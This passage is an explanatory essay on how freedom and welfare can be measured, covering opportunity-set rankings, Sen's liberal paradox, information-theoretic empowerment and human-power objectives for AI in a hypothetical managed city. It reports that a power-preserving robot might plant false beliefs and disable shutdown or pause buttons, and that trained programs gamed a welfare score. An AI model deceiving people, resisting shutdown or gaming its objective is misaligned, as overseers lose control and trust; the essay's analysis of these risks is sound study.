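Kreps started from assumptions about how a person ranks sets of options, not from these probabilities. He assumed that her ranking is consistent and that adding options never makes a set worse. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a set brings her no benefit, adding them to an expanded version of that set brings none either. He proved that anyone who meets these assumptions ranks sets as if she were adding up the value of the best option under each of several possible future tastes.

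This argument, like the option-value argument for keeping a reserve of teachers, shows only that somebody should keep the options open. Jill would still get 10 if the systems kept both careers available, correctly predicted her taste next year and assigned her the right one, so Kreps's formula gives no reason for her to make the choice herself.

Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, describes a version that needs no probabilities. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every taste the person might have. A choice between engineering and teaching then offers more freedom than engineering alone, but engineering alone and teaching alone can't be ranked against each other. The results depend heavily on which tastes are possible, and Foster explains that the method can give unchosen options no value at all or give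 every option the same value.

A formula that values options according to people's tastes is a problem in a city where the AI systems also run the schools. If the systems raised children to have narrow, predictable tastes, the options they withheld would lose their measured value. Under the formula, successfully producing adaptive preferences would then count as a reason to offer fewer options.

### Counting options

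Another approach ignores preferences and asks how much choice a set contains. Pattanaik and Xu (2016, the online edition of a 1990 paper), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three axioms:

1. Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one, doesn't change how they compare.

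These look harmless, but the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is a count of the options. An example with ways of getting to work shows why:

1. By the first axiom, {train} and {car} offer equal freedom. Add a bicycle to both, and {train, bicycle} equals {car, bicycle}.
2. {bicycle} and {bus} also offer equal freedom. Add a car to both, and {car, bicycle} equals {car, bus}.
3. So {train, bicycle} equals {car, bus}. The same method works for any two sets of the same size.
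4. By the second axiom, {train, bicycle} beats {train}. Add a car to both, and three options beat two. Repeating this shows that a larger set always beats a smaller one.

Foster finds that the counting result depends mostly on the first axiom. He weakens the other two, so that an extra option never reduces freedom and adding the same option to both sets never reverses their order. Sets are still ranked by their number of options, but the count may stop at some limit. For instance, the first five options could each add freedom and the sixth add nothing.

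Sen objects that the quality of options matters as well as their number. If only the number counts, three dreadful options offer as much freedom as three wonderful ones. Counting can give a badly wrong result in the managed city. Suppose a resident there can choose from 1,000 dinners but has one assigned job, while a woman elsewhere can choose from 20 dinners and 10 jobs. If an option is a combination of a job and a dinner, the resident has 1,000 options and the woman has 200, so by this count the resident is five times as free.

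*Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) surveys several repairs. One, from Pattanaik and Xu themselves, sorts similar options into groups and counts the groups. If all dinners are similar, the resident now has one option and the other woman has ten. Another repair measures how widely the options range, but it can imply that an option between two others adds nothing. A voter who could choose only between two extreme parties would gain no freedom when a moderate party joined the ballot. A third counts a set as freer only if it has both more options and a better best option, which leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

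Each repair to plain counting needs someone to judge which options are similar or good. Plain counting seems to avoid such judgments, but only by treating a career and a dessert as equally important.

None of these rankings measures domination either, because a servant with a kind master can have the same opportunity set as a free man. A supporter of the third position might still find them useful, but Pettit would need to know who can take the options away.

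### Two readers and one book

Sen's proof that efficiency can conflict with even a small guarantee of personal choice dates from 1970 and is known as the liberal paradox. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then famous for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, whom he calls Prude and Lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- *p*: Prude reads the book.
- *l*: Lewd reads the book.
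- *n*: nobody reads it.

Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

- Prude: *n*, *p*, *l*
- Lewd: *p*, *l*, *n*

Suppose society ranks the outcomes by two principles. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks the preferred outcome higher. If two outcomes differ only in whether a certain person reads the book, society ranks them as that person does.

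1. *n* and *p* differ only in whether Prude reads. He prefers *n*, so society ranks *n* above *p*.
2. *l* and *n* differ only in whether Lewd reads. He prefers *l*, so society ranks *l* above *n*.
3. Both men prefer *p* to *l*, so society ranks *p* above *l*.

The result is a cycle in which *n* beats *p*, *p* beats *l* and *l* beats *n*, so whatever society picks, it ranks another option higher. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both principles for every set of preferences people might have, even if it lets only two people each decide one such matter.

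Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. If Prude refuses to read, Lewd will take the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude has reason to waive his right and read the book himself to keep it from Lewd. Sen objected that such a bargain is hard to enforce, because someone would have to check that Prude was really reading.

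Nozick thought the mistake was to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. On his view, each man decides about his own reading, and society ranks only what those decisions leave open. Prude declines, Lewd reads, and the outcome is *l*. Both men would have preferred *p*, so Nozick's approach protects their rights but accepts an inefficient result.

A third reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences. If each man's preferences count only when they concern his own reading, *l* wins and the cycle disappears. That seems right for Prude and Lewd. It is harder to say that a mother's wish for her adult son to stop taking heroin shouldn't count, so an economist who uses this reply has to decide which preferences about other people's lives are meddlesome.

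The managed city is assumed to be efficient, and its residents choose their own entertainment. So they can't have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's unless they have also bargained over what each will read. A city cannot guarantee both efficiency and free choice of books for every possible population.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School proved a broader result in 2001. Suppose every resident of a city would have exactly the same welfare under two ways of running it, and a measure gives the freer one an extra point for freedom in itself. If the score changes smoothly with welfare, every resident could be made slightly better off under the less free arrangement and the freer one would still score higher.

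Kaplow and Shavell treat this as a reason to give freedom no weight of its own. A supporter of the fourth position can accept the result, but should then call the total a measure of how good or just the society is, since it no longer measures only welfare.

### Measuring power in bits

A machine that is supposed to protect people's freedom needs something it can calculate. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed "empowerment", which measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens next:

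empowerment = the highest possible value of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the future state *S* before anyone knows her action, *A*. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The difference is how much knowing her action reduces the uncertainty, and the formula uses the pattern of actions that makes this difference largest.

Empowerment is measured in bits. A woman who can choose between two rooms has 1 bit, and with eight rooms she has 3. If eight buttons all open the same door, she has 0 bits, so options that make no difference don't raise the score. If each of two buttons opens its own door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits.

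Christoph Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that robots could protect people by preserving their empowerment, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. A robot wouldn't need to know what a person wanted. It could unlock a door because she might want to go through, and avoid injuring her because an injured person can do less.

Empowerment, like a count of options, doesn't measure their quality. A choice from 1,000 dinners scores about 10 bits, while a choice from 50 careers scores 5.6. A robot that maximised empowerment could therefore replace a woman's choice of careers with a choice of dinners, because the swap would raise her score.

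Helping one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's AI assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that other staff struggle to organise their work. They tested this in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Assistance left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions.

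The simulated people followed fixed rules and couldn't adapt or complain, so these percentages don't predict how often real assistants harm bystanders. Yang and colleagues also found that more capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and that the assistant's objective made a large difference. A city could include everyone in the objective, but somebody would then have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

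### Adding up everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that does this. For each goal *g* that a person might have, a robot estimates *V*(*g*), the chance that she would achieve it if she had that goal. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what other people and the robot are likely to do. Her power is

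*W* = log₂ (the sum of *V*(*g*)² over all possible goals)

Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals a person can reliably achieve. Two goals she can achieve with certainty give a sum of 2, or 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50% chance each give a sum of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

The formula gives sensible results for the choice of a career. Suppose there are 50 possible careers:

| How a resident gets her career | Sum of *V*² | Power |
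|---|---|---|
| She chooses | 50 | 5.6 bits |
| The systems assign one she knows in advance | 1 | 0 bits |
| The systems hold a fair lottery | 1/50 | −5.6 bits |

Because the formula allows for mistakes, it also avoids rewarding the addition of options without limit. With thousands of options, people may choose so badly that their chance of getting any particular one falls. A robot that maximised empowerment instead would have no reason to shorten the list.

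Heitzig and Potham give each person a disempowerment score of 2 to the power −*W* and add up the scores. Someone who can certainly achieve any of *k* goals scores 1/*k*, so a person with one option scores 1, a person with two scores ½ and a person with a hundred scores 0.01. The robot tries to keep the total low, now and in the future. This strongly favours people with little power, because giving someone a second option lowers the total by ½, while giving someone a hundred-and-first lowers it by about 0.0001.

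Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Suppose two people have two options each, so their scores total 1. If one of them drops to a single option, her score alone is 1, so the total rises above 1 no matter how many options the other person gains.

That protection is much weaker in larger groups. Three people with two options each have a total of 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the other two get five each, the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and a lower total counts as an improvement. Raising the formula's setting ξ, which multiplies *W*, strengthens the protection. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a person's last choice is safe against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each. The standard setting of 1 protects her against gains to only one other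 person. In a city of a million, ξ would have to be about 20, and the total would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive much of the formula from axioms. One is that the goals' labels don't matter, only how achievable they are. This resembles Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom and has a similar result. A person who can certainly achieve any of *k* goals gets log₂ *k* bits, whatever the goals are. The resident with 1,000 dinners and one job still has about 10 bits, and the woman with 20 dinners and 10 jobs has 7.6.

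So the results depend heavily on which goals the programmer lists. Listing "has a good dinner" as one goal would give very different results from listing every dish separately.

The measure also doesn't fully capture domination. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people plan cautiously, as if it might do the worst thing it hasn't promised not to do. This gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, which Pettit would welcome. But the power score depends on what the robot is likely to do, so having a reliably kind master lowers a servant's score only by whatever the servant loses by being cautious.

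Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other unwelcome possibilities. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make their goals harder to achieve. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would often allow a pause button, but might disable that too if it considered itself useful enough. An AI manager that preserved its own position to empower residents is close to what the fourth position objects to.

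There is little experimental evidence so far. In the 2025 paper, a robot shared a simple grid with one simulated person, and a locked door blocked the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the idea can produce helpful behaviour, but it doesn't test the hardest part, which is dividing power among many people.

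### Averages that disagree

Even with a good measure of agency, a single welfare score requires combining that measure with everything else. Suppose inspectors score two societies from 0 to 1. The first is much like the managed city, and the second is mediocre at everything.

| | Order | Comfort | Agency | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed society | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
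| Balanced society | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10)^(1/3) ≈ 0.45

The managed society wins by the first method and loses badly by the second, although the inspectors' scores are the same.

A change of 0.1 in one score has the same effect on an arithmetic mean wherever the score starts, while a geometric mean responds to the proportional change. Doubling the managed society's agency from 0.10 to 0.20 raises its geometric mean from 0.45 to 0.57, while making its order perfect raises the mean only to 0.46. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, to a geometric mean in 2010, partly to make it harder for countries to offset a poor result in one area with a good result in another.

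The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in 2025, also uses a geometric mean. It scores chatbots' answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning and finances. A chatbot that gives excellent financial advice and terrible advice about relationships therefore gets a lower score than one that is fairly good at both. The benchmark measures the quality of what chatbots write, so a high score doesn't show that their users are flourishing.

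Neither mean is simply correct. The arithmetic result above is fragile, because the managed society loses its lead if agency's weight rises from a third to just over 35%. The geometric result depends on where the scale starts. If the inspectors decide that even the least free person has some agency, they might rescore agency to run from 0.5 to 1. The managed society's agency then becomes 0.55 and the balanced society's 0.825. Their geometric means become 0.79 and 0.70, so the managed society now leads, even though no one's freedom has changed.

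A geometric mean also penalizes very low scores heavily. If the inspectors gave the managed society 0 for agency, its overall score would be 0, the same as a society whose people had no agency and were also starving. Most people who think the managed society lacks something important would still not call the two societies equal.

### When trained programs optimise the score

Multiplying scores doesn't stop an optimiser from sacrificing one of them. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare score for regulating automation:

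HUF = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

In this formula, agency depends on employment, on whether pay reaches a living wage, and on how much of the time freed by automation goes to family and rest. Wellbeing rises with the hours people have for family and rest. Economic stability rises with income and employment and falls with inequality. Before automation, all three scores are about 1.

Kandasamy, an independent researcher, simulated an economy in which three programs acted as government, industry and population. One set followed rules from Kandasamy's analysis, and another learned by trial and error, with HUF as the reward. In a setting modelled on the United States, the analysis implied that it was best not to automate any work, with HUF at about 0.9. The trained programs mostly automated 25 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4, agency fell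 from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75, and HUF reached 1.4 to 1.7.

Kandasamy concludes that the programs satisfied the metric while defeating its purpose, because people got more free time but too little income to enjoy it. The general problem is easy to confirm by hand:

0.7 × 2.2 × 1 = 1.54

The preprint claims that multiplying the components prevents one from compensating for another. Multiplication prevents this completely only when a component is zero. Wellbeing can rise far above 1, so a large gain in wellbeing can outweigh a moderate loss of agency.

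The claim that people were too poor to enjoy their time is less well supported. Agency starts at 0.95 because 5% of people have no job, and it can fall further even if pay doesn't, so an agency score below 1 doesn't prove that wages are too low. By the paper's formula, a wellbeing score of 2.0 also requires at least 37% of the freed hours to go to family and rest, but the assumed share for the United States is 10%. So the programs may have redistributed more time than Kandasamy's conclusion suggests.

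The paper is a preprint, so its author could post it without peer review. The papers by Heitzig and Potham, by Yang and colleagues, and by Ruan and colleagues on flourishing are also preprints. Some preprints are excellent, but their simulations call for more caution than Sen's proof, which anyone can check by hand.

### Floors and separate scores

Kandasamy's remedy is to require a minimum level of redistribution, whatever the total score. A welfare measure could set a minimum for agency in the same way. If the minimum were 0.40, the managed society would fail with its score of 0.10, however comfortable its people were. Ruan and colleagues recommend this kind of safeguard.

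Anyone who sets a floor for agency has to justify why 0.40 is acceptable and 0.39 isn't. A system that maximised order and comfort subject to that floor would have no reason to raise agency above 0.40, and might hold it there for ever. Two floors can also conflict in an emergency, for instance if stopping an epidemic requires limits on movement. And a floor doesn't protect agency if the measure is poor. The managed city would meet any floor if inspectors measured agency by counting dinners.

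Another solution is to keep the scores separate, as Emergence World does with its eleven indicators. One society then counts as better overall only if it does at least as well on every indicator and better on at least one. By that test, neither the managed society nor the balanced one is better, and anyone who prefers one of them has to say how much order and comfort a given amount of agency is worth.

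Separate scores are inconvenient for a system that needs a single objective to maximise, but more useful to people deciding how they want to live. If the scores were merged into one index, Goodhart's law would probably lead to a rising total that hid a loss of freedom, and people would need the separate scores to notice. Some freedoms don't need a score between 0 and 1. Residents either can or can't vote to remove the systems, and a scorecard can report which is true without weighing the vote against other goods.
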